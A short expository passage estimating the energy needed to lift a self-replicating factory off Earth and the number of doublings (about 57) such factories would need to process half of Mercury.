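The space scenario would take little energy to start. Lifting a 1,000-tonne factory out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 6 × 10¹³ joules, and humanity uses that much in less than four seconds. Real rockets would need much more, but the harder task is designing a factory that can find its own materials, repair itself and make every part of a copy. Such a factory would need about 57 doublings to process half of Mercury. That would take 57 years if each doubling took a year, and less than five if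 each took a month.
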